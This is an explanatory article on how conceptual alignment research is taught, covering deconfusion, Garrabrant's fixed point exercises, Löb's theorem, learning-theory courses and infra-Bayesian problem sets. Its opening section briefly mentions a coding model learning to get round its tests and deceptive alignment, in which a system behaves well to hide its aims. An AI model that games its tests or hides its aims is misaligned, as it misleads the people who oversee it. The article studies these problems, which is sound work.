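# Exercises and Curricula for Teaching Conceptual Alignment Research

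## What conceptual alignment research asks of a learner

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, rather than by writing a goal into it line by line. The system can score well without pursuing what the measure stood for. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to get round them. Nate Soares compares this danger to human evolution in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), a post written with colleagues at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who play video games and use birth control. Soares fears that heavy optimisation will likewise produce AI systems whose internal targets differ from the ones their makers selected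 for.

Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and proof, whereas empirical alignment research relies on experiments on models. An empirical researcher might ask whether a change in training makes a coding model cheat on its tests less often, then train the model both ways and count how often each version cheats. A conceptual researcher might ask what it means for an agent to choose its best action when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Nobody can measure this yet, because there is no agreed definition of "choose" that fits the case. Conceptual researchers have proposed many ways of teaching their work, from mathematical problem sets to seminars that require no output. They differ over method largely because they disagree about what the skill consists of and how to tell whether a learner has improved.

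Adam Shimi and Joe Carlsmith define conceptual alignment research differently. Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) divides research by method. Conceptual work clarifies ideas such as deception or power-seeking and looks for solutions to the problems that emerge, while applied work tests those ideas and adapts machine learning to them. Shimi meant to classify research, not people, and thought that either half would fail alone. Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) classifies research by how people judge it. Research is conceptual to the extent that neither experiments nor formal methods, such as checking a proof, can show whether it is good by the time someone has to decide. On this narrower definition, a proof about an idealised agent is easy enough to judge as mathematics, but whether that agent resembles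 any machine worth worrying about is still a conceptual question. Questions can also stop being conceptual. Carlsmith notes that some hypotheses about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to hide its aims, became testable as models improved.

Agent foundations is the branch of conceptual alignment research that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals, reasoning and self-reference. Its name comes from Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's first research agenda, whose topics include decision theory and logical uncertainty (roughly, how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved). The question about choosing belongs to this branch. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a person playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts in.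 The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, so the best action is the input whose output scores highest. The robot has no such function, because its action is itself a fact about the world, and it only ever takes one action.

*Agent Foundations: Not Really Math, Not Really Science* (Altair, 2025) describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. Altair plans no experiments because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. He compares his work most closely to that of Alan Turing, who wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Altair suspects that Turing's 1936 paper owed nothing to experiments.

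### Deconfusion and frames

Soares wants this work to produce deconfusion more than a stock of theorems. By deconfusion he means replacing muddled concepts with ones clear enough to reason with reliably, so that a person can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused about it.

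The trouble is that "how many" had no settled meaning for infinite collections until the late nineteenth century, when Georg Cantor defined two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The child's puzzle then becomes a precise question, whether the counting numbers plus eight new objects can be paired off with the counting numbers alone. They can, if the new objects get the numbers 1 to 8 and every old number n moves to n + 8. Subtracting infinity from both sides has no definite result, because taking an infinite collection away from an infinite one can leave nothing, eight things, or infinitely many.

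Soares was no longer confused about infinity by the age of twenty. By his own account he was no Cantor, but he had encountered better concepts. Once someone has achieved deconfusion, others can acquire it through an ordinary course. He tells a similar story about electromagnetism. Michael Faraday worked from an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed their content in three lines. Any physics student can now learn Maxwell's equations, but a learner of conceptual alignment research wants to be able to do what Maxwell did with Faraday's notes, which very few courses try to teach.

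Formalizing an idea is not enough to deconfuse it. Shimi warns that a formal model looks so much more like serious research than the fuzzy intuition behind it that people can forget they set out to clarify the intuition. Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation is a favourite success story in the field, but Shimi points out that Garrabrant has since argued that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted.

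A frame is a concept, often mathematical, that guides what people ask about a situation and what they ignore. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* uses the example of information theory, which Claude Shannon invented at Bell Labs. The theory gave engineers a new way to think about the telephone system, in which they could treat the content of a message separately from how it was transmitted. Earlier practice had tied the two tightly together. Practical compression methods for fitting more calls onto a wire came later.

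### The parts of the skill

Accounts of the work differ in emphasis, but five abilities recur in them, and a teacher could try to train each by itself.

Mathematical fluency is the most familiar requirement. Soares wrote in 2018 that, previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to add a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician. *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a guide for newcomers from the Moonshot Alignment Program, gives them the task of finding simple mathematical definitions of "wanting", "agency" and "preference" that are also biologically plausible. A person who has never written a definition and proved something from it will struggle to begin. It is less clear how much mathematics a beginner needs. Shimi thinks it is false that people can contribute nothing without extremely advanced mathematics, though he reports that MIRI's example led people he talked to,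 and at one time himself, to believe it.

A learner may also know a theorem well but never think of it when it would be useful. John Wentworth's *Framing Practicum*, a series of exercises on mathematical frames, is based on the claim that the hard part is noticing where a concept applies. Once learners notice, they can use the concept to work out which questions to ask and which approximations to make. Wentworth hopes that practice on known cases will help people find frames for problems that nobody yet understands.

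Making a vague idea precise is the ability closest to deconfusion itself. The method is to propose a meaning, try it on a case, and propose another when it fails. Soares gives an example that he could not finish. A program that plays Go seems unlikely to take over the world however much computing power it has, apparently because it reasons only about the board. Some dangers, then, seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot mean reasoning about the universe as physics describes it, since ancient humans reasoned well without knowing that physical equations existed. It might mean building small internal models of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares stops without a definition, which he takes as a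 sign that the field cannot yet state its own problem. He regards stating a problem precisely as half the work.

Finding the flaw in a proposal can call for real mathematics. Suppose the robot from *Embedded Agency* may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The usual method weighs outcomes by their probabilities. To value the ten, the robot needs the probability of an outcome B given the action A of taking the ten:

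P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If the robot knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the ten, P(A) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. The robot could instead reason by proof. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant show that a robot running this program takes the five if it has enough time to search. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose S had a proof. The robot would find it and take the five. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the robot's own logic is strong enough to prove this. By Löb's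 theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S. In symbols, this is □(□S → S) → □S, where □ means "it is provable that". So the robot proves S and takes the five because of that proof, even though the second half of S is true only because the robot doesn't take the ten.

Flaws of this sort also turn up in laboratory science. A reply to Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment writing appears, describes enormous differences between published figures for how fast the brain reabsorbs neurotransmitters. The commenter attributed the differences to a false assumption behind one of the measurements, which more data of the same kind would not have revealed. A strict empiricist might have concluded instead that biology is messy.

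Before any of this, a researcher has to choose a question, which is the ability researchers describe least well. Altair admits that people in agent foundations are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Soares says that MIRI once required new hires to match its research taste extremely closely, meaning roughly that they shared its sense of which problems were worth the effort, and that it could relax this requirement somewhat once it understood the field better. This suggests that taste was making up for missing knowledge of the field, which is a problem for teachers because such knowledge is much easier to teach than taste.

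### Why it is hard to teach

Students in a mature science learn largely from solved problems, which the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called exemplars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, exemplars suggest new puzzles and ways to approach them, and set the standard for judging answers. Kuhn contrasted mature science with a "pre-paradigm" period, in which competing schools differ in their procedures, theories and even metaphysical assumptions, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals.

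Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from an agent foundations group, takes this to mean that researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, though it adds that they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. Not everyone uses the word so precisely. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* said that most people who apply it to alignment do not seem to have read Kuhn.

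This means teachers have no answer key for most of the questions. Carlsmith writes that people think about a conceptual question, argue, and come to a view, but never get an answer to check it against. He considers the human record at judging such work fairly weak, and cites the persistent disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a learner who asks two experienced people for a verdict may well get conflicting ones.

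Errors can also survive for years. Soares recalls that conversations about AI risk in 1998 went in circles, and that people who later became serious thinkers on the subject, including some of his colleagues, said things that now sound confused, for example that people could always just unplug a dangerous machine. A commenter on Altair's essay objects that agent foundations researchers make this problem worse by not running the tests they could, since humans and present-day models are both agents to some degree. Whether good arguments can replace such tests remains in dispute.

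Institutions had not filled the gap either when Shimi wrote in 2021. Universities taught the programming and machine learning that applied alignment work needs, but a newcomer to conceptual work had no course to take. Newcomers also had no referees to learn from, because machine-learning conferences almost never published conceptual work. Shimi wrote that the few new conceptual researchers were people who had struggled with posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, for long enough to work out what was going on.

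### What an exercise has to supply

Any exercise in conceptual research needs a task that a learner can start on, feedback that separates good attempts from bad ones, and some reason to expect that practice will improve original research. Psychologists call this effect "transfer" when the practice tasks differ from the work they prepare for.

These requirements conflict. Proving a textbook theorem is a clear task with firm feedback, because a competent reader can point to a gap in the proof. But the textbook's author has already chosen the question and made it precise, so the student practises neither. Working on an open alignment problem uses every part of the skill at once, but the learner may have no idea whether a week's work was worth anything.

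People who design exercises have settled on different compromises. Some want learners to master the mathematics first by proving the theorems that agent foundations relies on. Others want to drill habits of thought, such as spotting where a concept applies, until they become automatic. Others start beginners on the alignment problem itself because they think its real difficulties do not show up in substitutes. Organisers of reading groups and writing programmes expect people to learn judgement by explaining ideas to others and hearing the objections. Those who run open-ended seminars remove deadlines and required results because they believe both push people towards safe questions. Some people doubt that teaching creates the ability to do this research at all, and would put the effort into finding those who already have it.

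## Proving fixed point theorems as preparation for agent foundations

Agent foundations has its own problem set, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018). Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, developed the problems with Sam Eisenstat's help. They come in three sets, on topology, diagonalization and iteration. The contents page of the *Fixed Points* sequence gives the total as about 30, but there are 36 numbered items, one of which only asks solvers to think about how the others are related.

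A fixed point of a function is an input x that the function returns unchanged, so f(x) = x. On the real numbers, squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, while adding 1 has none. A fixed point theorem gives conditions under which a function must have at least one fixed point.

Fixed points turn up wherever a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose a candidate's supporters tend to stay at home when they expect her to win, so that if a pollster announces that she will win with probability p, her real chance becomes 0.8 − p/2. If the pollster announces 0.8, her chance drops to 0.4. The only accurate announcement is the fixed point, 8/15, or about 0.53. The agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe are often in the pollster's position, because they have to reason about themselves.

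When people ask Garrabrant what mathematics to study for agent foundations, he tells them that he has found the introductory course in every subfield helpful and the later courses much less so. He also tells them to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems, which he considers nearly the same advice because these theorems occur all over mathematics. He divides pure mathematics into five fields and finds a fixed point theorem in each: Lawvere's theorem in algebra, Banach's in analysis, Brouwer's in topology, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in logic, and Sperner's lemma in combinatorics.

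Garrabrant writes that the exercises "aren't directly connected to AI safety", though he thinks they are quite useful as preparation. He claims only that fixed points are central to his own way of thinking about agent foundations. Readers need little beyond a first course in each subject to attempt the problems. He suggests doing them alone or in a local MIRIx study group, or using them as a list of introductory mathematics to learn. He also invites readers to show off by finding mistakes in the questions.

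### From a coloured path to Brouwer's theorem

The topological set opens with a row of dots joined by edges. Each dot is blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green. The student has to show that an odd number of edges join dots of different colours. This is Sperner's lemma in one dimension.

If five dots along a path are coloured blue, green, green, blue, green, the colour changes along three edges, the first, third and fourth. The number of changes is odd for any path of blue and green dots that starts blue and ends green, because an even number of changes would bring the colour back to blue.

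One solver proved the lemma in about three related ways before finding an approach that also worked for the harder problems later in the set. This approach recolours the middle dots one at a time. If a dot's two neighbours have different colours, exactly one of its edges is two-coloured, whichever colour the dot has. If the neighbours match, recolouring the dot changes its number of two-coloured edges from zero to two, or from two to zero. Recolouring therefore never changes whether the total is odd or even. Once every middle dot is green, only the first edge has two colours, so the total is 1, and the original total must also have been odd.

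Exercise 2 is the intermediate value theorem. Let f be a continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≥ 0. Then f(x) = 0 for some x in that range. Garrabrant hints that a proof using the coloured path will be helpful later.

For example, let f(x) = x² − 1/2 and put dots at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Colour a dot blue if f is negative there and green otherwise. The left end is blue, since f(0) = −0.5, and the right end is green, since f(1) = 0.5. By Sperner's lemma, some edge has two colours, and here it is the edge from 0.7, where f is −0.01, to 0.8, where f is 0.14. With a grid of hundredths, the two-coloured edge runs from 0.70 to 0.71, and with thousandths, from 0.707 to 0.708. The edges shrink toward 1/√2, or 0.7071…, where f is zero.

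A function that crosses zero several times needs more care, because the two-coloured edges chosen from successive grids may jump about. The solver can deal with this by using the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. From any endless list of points in a bounded region, one can pick an endless sublist that closes in on a single point. Choose one two-coloured edge from each grid, then pick a sublist whose blue ends close in on some x. The green ends close in on the same x, because the edges shrink to nothing. Since f is continuous, f(x) is a limit of negative values and cannot be above 0. It is also a limit of values that are zero or more, so it cannot be below 0. Therefore f(x) = 0. (If f(0) is exactly 0, the left end is not blue, but then x = 0 is already a solution.)

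One solver could not see why this problem needs Sperner's lemma. Another pointed out that you can prove the theorem by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half where the sign changes. The hint to use the lemma makes sense only once the problems move to two dimensions, where a point is no longer just to the left or right of the one you want.

Exercise 3, Brouwer's theorem in one dimension, now has a short proof. Let f be continuous, with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 inclusive, and let h(x) = x − f(x). Then h(0) = −f(0) ≤ 0 and h(1) = 1 − f(1) ≥ 0. By exercise 2, h(x) = 0 for some x, so f(x) = x. The pollster therefore always has a correct announcement available if the voters react continuously. The theorem fails without the end points. Halving a number strictly between 0 and 1 gives another number in that range, but the only fixed point of halving is 0.

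Most of the remaining problems repeat this progression in higher dimensions. In exercise 4, the path becomes a triangle cut into n² smaller triangles. The corners are red, blue or green, and each side of the large triangle excludes one colour. The solver must show that an odd number of the small triangles have all three colours. Exercises 5 to 7 lead to Brouwer's theorem for any bounded flat shape that includes its boundary and has no dents or holes. Exercises 9 and 10 extend the results to any number of dimensions.

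The last three exercises deal with functions that jump. Suppose contrary voters are certain to elect the candidate if the announced probability is below 1/2, and certain to reject her otherwise. Then no announcement is right, and Brouwer's theorem does not help because the voters' response is not continuous. Kakutani's theorem (exercise 13) applies if the response at exactly 1/2 may be any probability from 0 to 1. The pollster can then announce 1/2 and be right.

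### Fixed points that jump

In exercise 8, Garrabrant asks solvers to reflect on how non-constructive these proofs are, meaning that they show a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it. As an example, he asks for a family of functions f_t, one for each t from 0 to 1, that changes continuously with t, but for which it is impossible to choose a fixed point of each f_t so that the chosen point also changes continuously.

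A short solution is to slide every point sideways. Let f_t(x) = x + t − 1/2, with outputs below 0 replaced by 0 and outputs above 1 replaced by 1. At t = 0.49, every point moves 0.01 to the left or stops at 0, so 0 is the only fixed point. At t = 0.51, every point below 1 moves to the right, so 1 is the only fixed point. At t = 1/2, every point is fixed. The functions at 0.49 and 0.51 never differ by more than 0.02, but the chosen fixed point must be 0 for every t below 1/2 and 1 for every t above it, so it jumps at 1/2 whichever point is chosen there.

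So someone who knows a function to within a hundredth may have no idea where its fixed point is. Repeated halving does not solve this problem, because it requires knowing exactly whether a value is above or below zero. A reader of the sequence added that some computable continuous functions from a square to itself have no computable fixed points.

The same problem appears in game theory. Kakutani's theorem implies that games have Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Garrabrant says Nash equilibria are hard to compute and feel arbitrary, and thinks they inherit both problems from the topological theorems.

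Agent foundations researchers have also relied on these theorems, using Brouwer's to construct logical inductors, which are procedures for handling logical uncertainty. A logical inductor treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices and has to set prices that traders cannot exploit. One way to adjust a price is to raise it when traders want to buy and lower it when they want to sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. If the traders' orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that there are prices this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the traders either want neither to buy nor to sell a statement, or are buying at 1 or selling at 0, where they cannot make a profit.

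Agent foundations researchers used Kakutani's fixed point theorem in their work on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases, and Kakutani's theorem shows that a consistent set of such answers exists.

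### The diagonal argument and Löb's theorem

Diagonal arguments go back to Cantor. Each row of this table is a function that assigns true (T) or false (F) to the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | T | F | T |
| Function 2 | F | F | T |
| Function 3 | T | T | T |

The entries on the diagonal are T, F, T. Flipping each one gives a new function, F, T, F. It differs from function 1 at input 1, from function 2 at input 2 and from function 3 at input 3, so it is not in the table. The same construction works for an infinite table, so no table of this kind can list every function from its row labels to T and F. In *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises*, solvers use this idea to show that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

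In exercise 3, Garrabrant reverses the argument. Suppose a table did contain every possible row, and let f be any rule for changing an entry, such as flipping it. Let g(s)(t) be the entry in row s and column t. Applying f to the diagonal entries gives a row h, where h(s) = f(g(s)(s)). By assumption h is in the table, say as row r. Its entry in column r is both g(r)(r) and f(g(r)(r)), so this entry is a fixed point of f. Flipping has no fixed point, which is why the table of truth values could not be complete.

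One solver's whole answer to exercise 3 was that there can be only one possible entry, so "use that one". This was right, because for ordinary sets a complete table is impossible unless there is exactly one possible entry. The construction becomes useful when the rows are programs or formulas rather than all functions. In exercise 9 the rows are formulas of arithmetic with one blank, and solvers fill the blank with a number that encodes a sentence. This gives them the diagonal lemma: for every such formula φ there is a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "φ holds of the code number of ψ". If φ means "is not provable", then ψ is equivalent to the statement that ψ is not provable.

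Exercise 11 is Löb's theorem, which makes the robot in *Embedded Agency* take the five-dollar bill. The solver assumes that arithmetic proves □ψ → ψ (where □ means "provable") and must show that it proves ψ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that is provably equivalent to □A → ψ. The proof then continues within arithmetic as follows.

1. If A is provable, then □A → ψ is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
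2. If A is provable, then □A is also provable, because arithmetic can check a proof.
3. Combining these, if A is provable then ψ is provable, or in symbols □A → □ψ.
4. Since □ψ → ψ, it follows that □A → ψ.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to A, so arithmetic has now proved A. It therefore proves □A, and by line 4 it proves ψ.

Löb's theorem limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning. An agent that builds a successor would like to rely on whatever the successor proves. If both use the same logic, this means accepting □φ → φ for every statement φ. But by the theorem, an agent that can prove □φ → φ can prove φ, so an agent that can prove the implication for every φ can prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

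Löb's theorem can also make cooperation possible. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares recommends work by Barasz and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These programs choose their moves based on what they can prove about each other. Suppose a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate plays against an exact copy of itself, and let C be the statement that the program cooperates. A proof of C would make it cooperate, so □C → C. By Löb's theorem, C is provable, so both copies cooperate without getting stuck in an endless loop of simulating each other.

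Some of the research posts in Garrabrant's sequence combine the topological and diagonal ideas. In exercise 6, solvers show that no space X has a continuous map onto the space of continuous functions from X to a circle. If one existed, every continuous function from the circle to itself would have a fixed point, but a small rotation has none. This argument doesn't rule out such a map when the circle is replaced by the interval from 0 to 1, because every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The converse Lawvere problem is whether a space X with such a map exists for the interval. *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) poses a stronger version, and *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) answers the original question "in spirit". It shows that, given a reflective oracle,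 a single program can match the output probabilities of every program that uses the oracle and outputs 0 or 1. Flipping the output no longer causes a contradiction, because it changes a probability p to 1 − p, which leaves 1/2 fixed.

### Finding a fixed point by repetition

The pollster with the complacent supporters could find the right announcement by trial. She announces 0, and the real chance is 0.8. She announces 0.8, and the real chance becomes 0.4. Announcing each new chance in turn gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5375. Each step halves the distance to 8/15, because a change in the announcement changes the real chance by half as much.

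A function is a contraction if, for some number q below 1, any two outputs are at most q times as far apart as their inputs. In *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises*, solvers prove Banach's theorem, which says that a contraction on any space with no missing limit points has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the function repeatedly from any starting point converges to it exponentially fast. The trouble in exercise 8 of the topological set cannot occur here. There cannot be two fixed points, because the function would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction must shrink it.

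The same q must work for every pair of points. The function x + 1/x, defined on the numbers from 1 upwards, brings any two points closer together but has no fixed point. Applying it repeatedly from 1 gives 2, 2.5, 2.9, and values that keep growing forever. Several solvers found this example or a similar one for exercise 3.

Banach's theorem yields convergence results, including one for gradient descent, the method of repeated small downhill steps used in most machine learning. For the function x², whose slope is 2x, a step of a quarter of the slope takes x to x − 2x/4 = x/2, which is a contraction with q = 1/2. In exercise 4, solvers prove the same kind of result for any smooth, bowl-shaped function with bounded curvature. A neural network's error is not bowl-shaped, so the exercise does not explain why training works in practice. A set of university notes, *Solving Equations by Fixed Point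 Iteration (of Contraction Mappings)*, treats Newton's method for solving equations as another case of iteration. Exercises 6 to 10 replace distance with order and end with the theorem that two sets have the same size if each fits inside the other.

### What solvers made of the problems

Garrabrant thanks the many participants in the AI Summer Fellows Program who tested the problems and noticed errors. MIRI ran this free programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. The announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, describes a group of 20 to 24 people and crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. The testing improved the questions, but there is little evidence of what the participants gained, because Garrabrant reports no scores and no comparison with participants who spent their time on something else.

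After publication, solvers posted answers behind spoiler tags and corrected one another's mistakes. In exercise 9 of the diagonalization set, one person defined the sentence ψ by a formula that contained the code number of ψ. Another pointed out that this number does not exist until ψ has been defined, and that the purpose of the diagonal lemma is to get around this circularity. Someone else offered a counterexample to exercise 6 that maps two real numbers x and y to the point on a circle at angle x + y. This map reaches every point of the circle, but the exercise concerns maps that reach every continuous function into the circle, which is much harder. In the iteration set, a commenter pointed out that a solver's proof of Banach's theorem showed there was at most one fixed point, but not that one existed.

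Solvers also found faults in the problems. One noticed an unnecessary condition in the iteration set, and the author removed it. Another was stuck for some time on exercise 10 of the diagonalization set, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the standard proof uses facts about provability that Garrabrant introduces only in exercise 11.

One person stopped at exercise 7 of the diagonalization set and later started over. On the second attempt, they wrote the property that the new function needed in logical notation. The function had to differ from every row somewhere, and the simplest place to differ from row x was at input x. This solved exercises 1, 2 and 4 almost immediately, and most of exercise 6. They had found what the problems had in common, which Garrabrant asks people to think about in the last exercise of the set.

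In March 2019 MIRI added a note to Soares's guide suggesting the exercises to anyone who wanted a specific problem set. A further note in June 2022 recommended starting with other resources and did not mention the exercises. In the comments on Garrabrant's introduction, someone asked how long a decent programmer with two hours a day would need to get from basic algebra to a technical MIRI paper. A reader who had been in a similar position at the start of 2018 reported being able to work through logical induction by the end of that year, but did not say whether or how much the exercises had helped.

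The most direct doubt came from someone who had solved nearly all of the topological problems. They were "very glad" that Garrabrant had written them, and preferred the proof of Brouwer's theorem from Sperner's lemma to the usual one, but were "kinda skeptical about usefulness towards alignment". Another person, stuck on the higher-dimensional version of Sperner's lemma, asked for a hint because learning the necessary geometry seemed far removed from mathematics useful for AI risk. The higher dimensions matter for research because a logical inductor sets prices for many statements at once, and each price adds a dimension. But a researcher can use Brouwer's theorem there without being able to prove it. The case for the exercises therefore depends on what people gain from finding the proofs themselves, and Garrabrant offers only his own judgement about that.

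## Courses that teach the mathematics of alignment

Fixed point theorems are a small part of the mathematics that alignment researchers use. The first plans for a fuller education were reading lists. Soares's guide to MIRI's research leads from introductory textbooks to papers on a handful of MIRI's own topics, because it was meant to bring readers to the edge of that research. John Wentworth's study guide covers a wider range of fields, because he thinks nobody can yet say which ones the solution to alignment will draw on. Neither list provides a teacher, a timetable or anyone to check proofs. Organisers of later courses have tried to provide all three.

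### Six weeks of learning theory

In early 2025, Gergely of ALTER, a non-profit research group, and Kōshin of the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training centre, announced an online course in what they called mathematical AI alignment. Gergely, the lecturer, has a mathematics doctorate from Stanford and had spent two years working on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that learn. The course was to run for six weeks from the week of 17 March, with a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems each week.

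The plan grew out of a long set of questions Gergely wrote for a workshop in 2024. He and Kōshin wanted to teach everything needed to answer them, up to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism, but saw that this would take much longer than six weeks. They treated the course as a trial of the first part. The course's subjects included bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

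Applicants had to submit written solutions to two entry questions, one fairly straightforward and one hard. The organisers welcomed partial answers, since they also used the solutions to set the level of the course. They expected the skill of a university mathematics student but little specialist knowledge. Each participant was to pay $200 and get back $25 for every week attended, whether or not they had solved the problems, and $50 for finishing, so anyone who completed the course would pay nothing. ARIA, a British government research funder, covered the cost. The organisers had no concrete plans for a second run.

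The course covers sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given reliability. Suppose a learner has 100 candidate rules for sorting messages into safe and dangerous, one of which is always right. The learner looks at labelled messages, discards every rule that misclassifies any of them, and picks any rule that survives. How many messages does it need to be 95% sure of picking a rule that errs on at most 10% of messages?

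A rule is bad if it classifies a random message correctly with probability below 0.9. The probability that a bad rule classifies m independent messages all correctly is therefore below 0.9ᵐ. There are at most 99 bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them does this is below 99 × 0.9ᵐ, which falls under 0.05 when m reaches 73.

With 10,000 rules instead of 100, the same calculation gives 116 messages, only 43 more. Reducing the error to 1% has a larger effect, requiring 756 messages even with the original 100 rules.

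The calculation doesn't work if there are infinitely many rules, such as "dangerous if the score is above t" for every number t. Learning theorists then use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For these rules it is 1, because they can label a single score either way, but with two different scores no rule can mark the lower one dangerous and the higher one safe. If the VC dimension is small, the number of examples needed stays manageable even with infinitely many rules.

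All of this assumes that one of the candidate rules is right. If none is, which learning theorists call nonrealizability, the learner may discard every rule it has. An agent smaller than the world it is trying to predict can hardly avoid nonrealizability.

### Reinventing infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for hard cases in which the true environment may lie outside everything the agent can consider, or in which the environment can simulate what the agent will do later and reward or punish it now. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the theory builds on "imprecise probability". Roughly, the agent keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does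 worst.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.4, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails has a worst-case value of 0.3. Half of each ticket pays 0.5 whatever happens. This is more than 0.35, the average of the two worst cases, because the chance of heads that is worst for one ticket is best for the other. A function is called concave if its value for a mixture is always at least the average of its values for the parts.

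The original posts are long and hard, and their authors no longer recommend them as an introduction. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) is an alternative problem sheet modelled on Garrabrant's fixed point exercises. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, thought that people can learn only a limited amount by reading about a theory without applying it, and wanted solvers to invent most of the basics themselves. Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary.

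The early problems are about ordinary graphs. Solvers first show that if a function maps every weighted average of inputs to the same weighted average of their values, it must be linear plus a constant, so its graph is a straight line. They then show that a continuous concave function is the lower edge of all the straight lines lying on or above it. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x², then for every number a, the line 1 + a² − 2ax exceeds f(x) by (x − a)². This difference is zero at x = a and positive everywhere else, so the lines never go below the curve, and each point on the curve has a line touching it.

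One solver proved the general case by choosing a point just above the curve. The region under a concave curve is convex, so some straight line passes through the point and stays above the whole region. Moving the point down brings the line as close to the curve as one likes.

The later problems replace the numbers x with payoffs that depend on an uncertain outcome, and the lines with ways of weighting the outcomes. The same reasoning shows that a concave valuation with a few further properties is the worst value over a set of weightings, as with the coin. At the end, the solver recognized this as "worst case selection" and called it "neat."

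One commenter on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* noticed a missing condition in the definition of a vector space. Another worried that people new to proofs might "think they've proven something when they really haven't", and suggested pointing them to a guide to writing proofs. The solver above did only part of problem 4, expecting to learn little from the rest. Appel has described the exercises as like the back-of-the-chapter section of a textbook, with little motivation or philosophy and uneven difficulty. To even out the difficulty, Appel would need feedback from someone who had worked through all of them.

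### The Iliad Intensive

The largest of these courses is the Iliad Intensive, which began in London in April 2026. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, chose 16 participants from 40 applicants. They studied from ten until six, five days a week, for four weeks, and received $5,000 towards travel and housing. The organisers compare the course to ARENA, which trains people in the engineering side of alignment research, but say theirs has more mathematics and less coding. According to *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, the organisers look mainly for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

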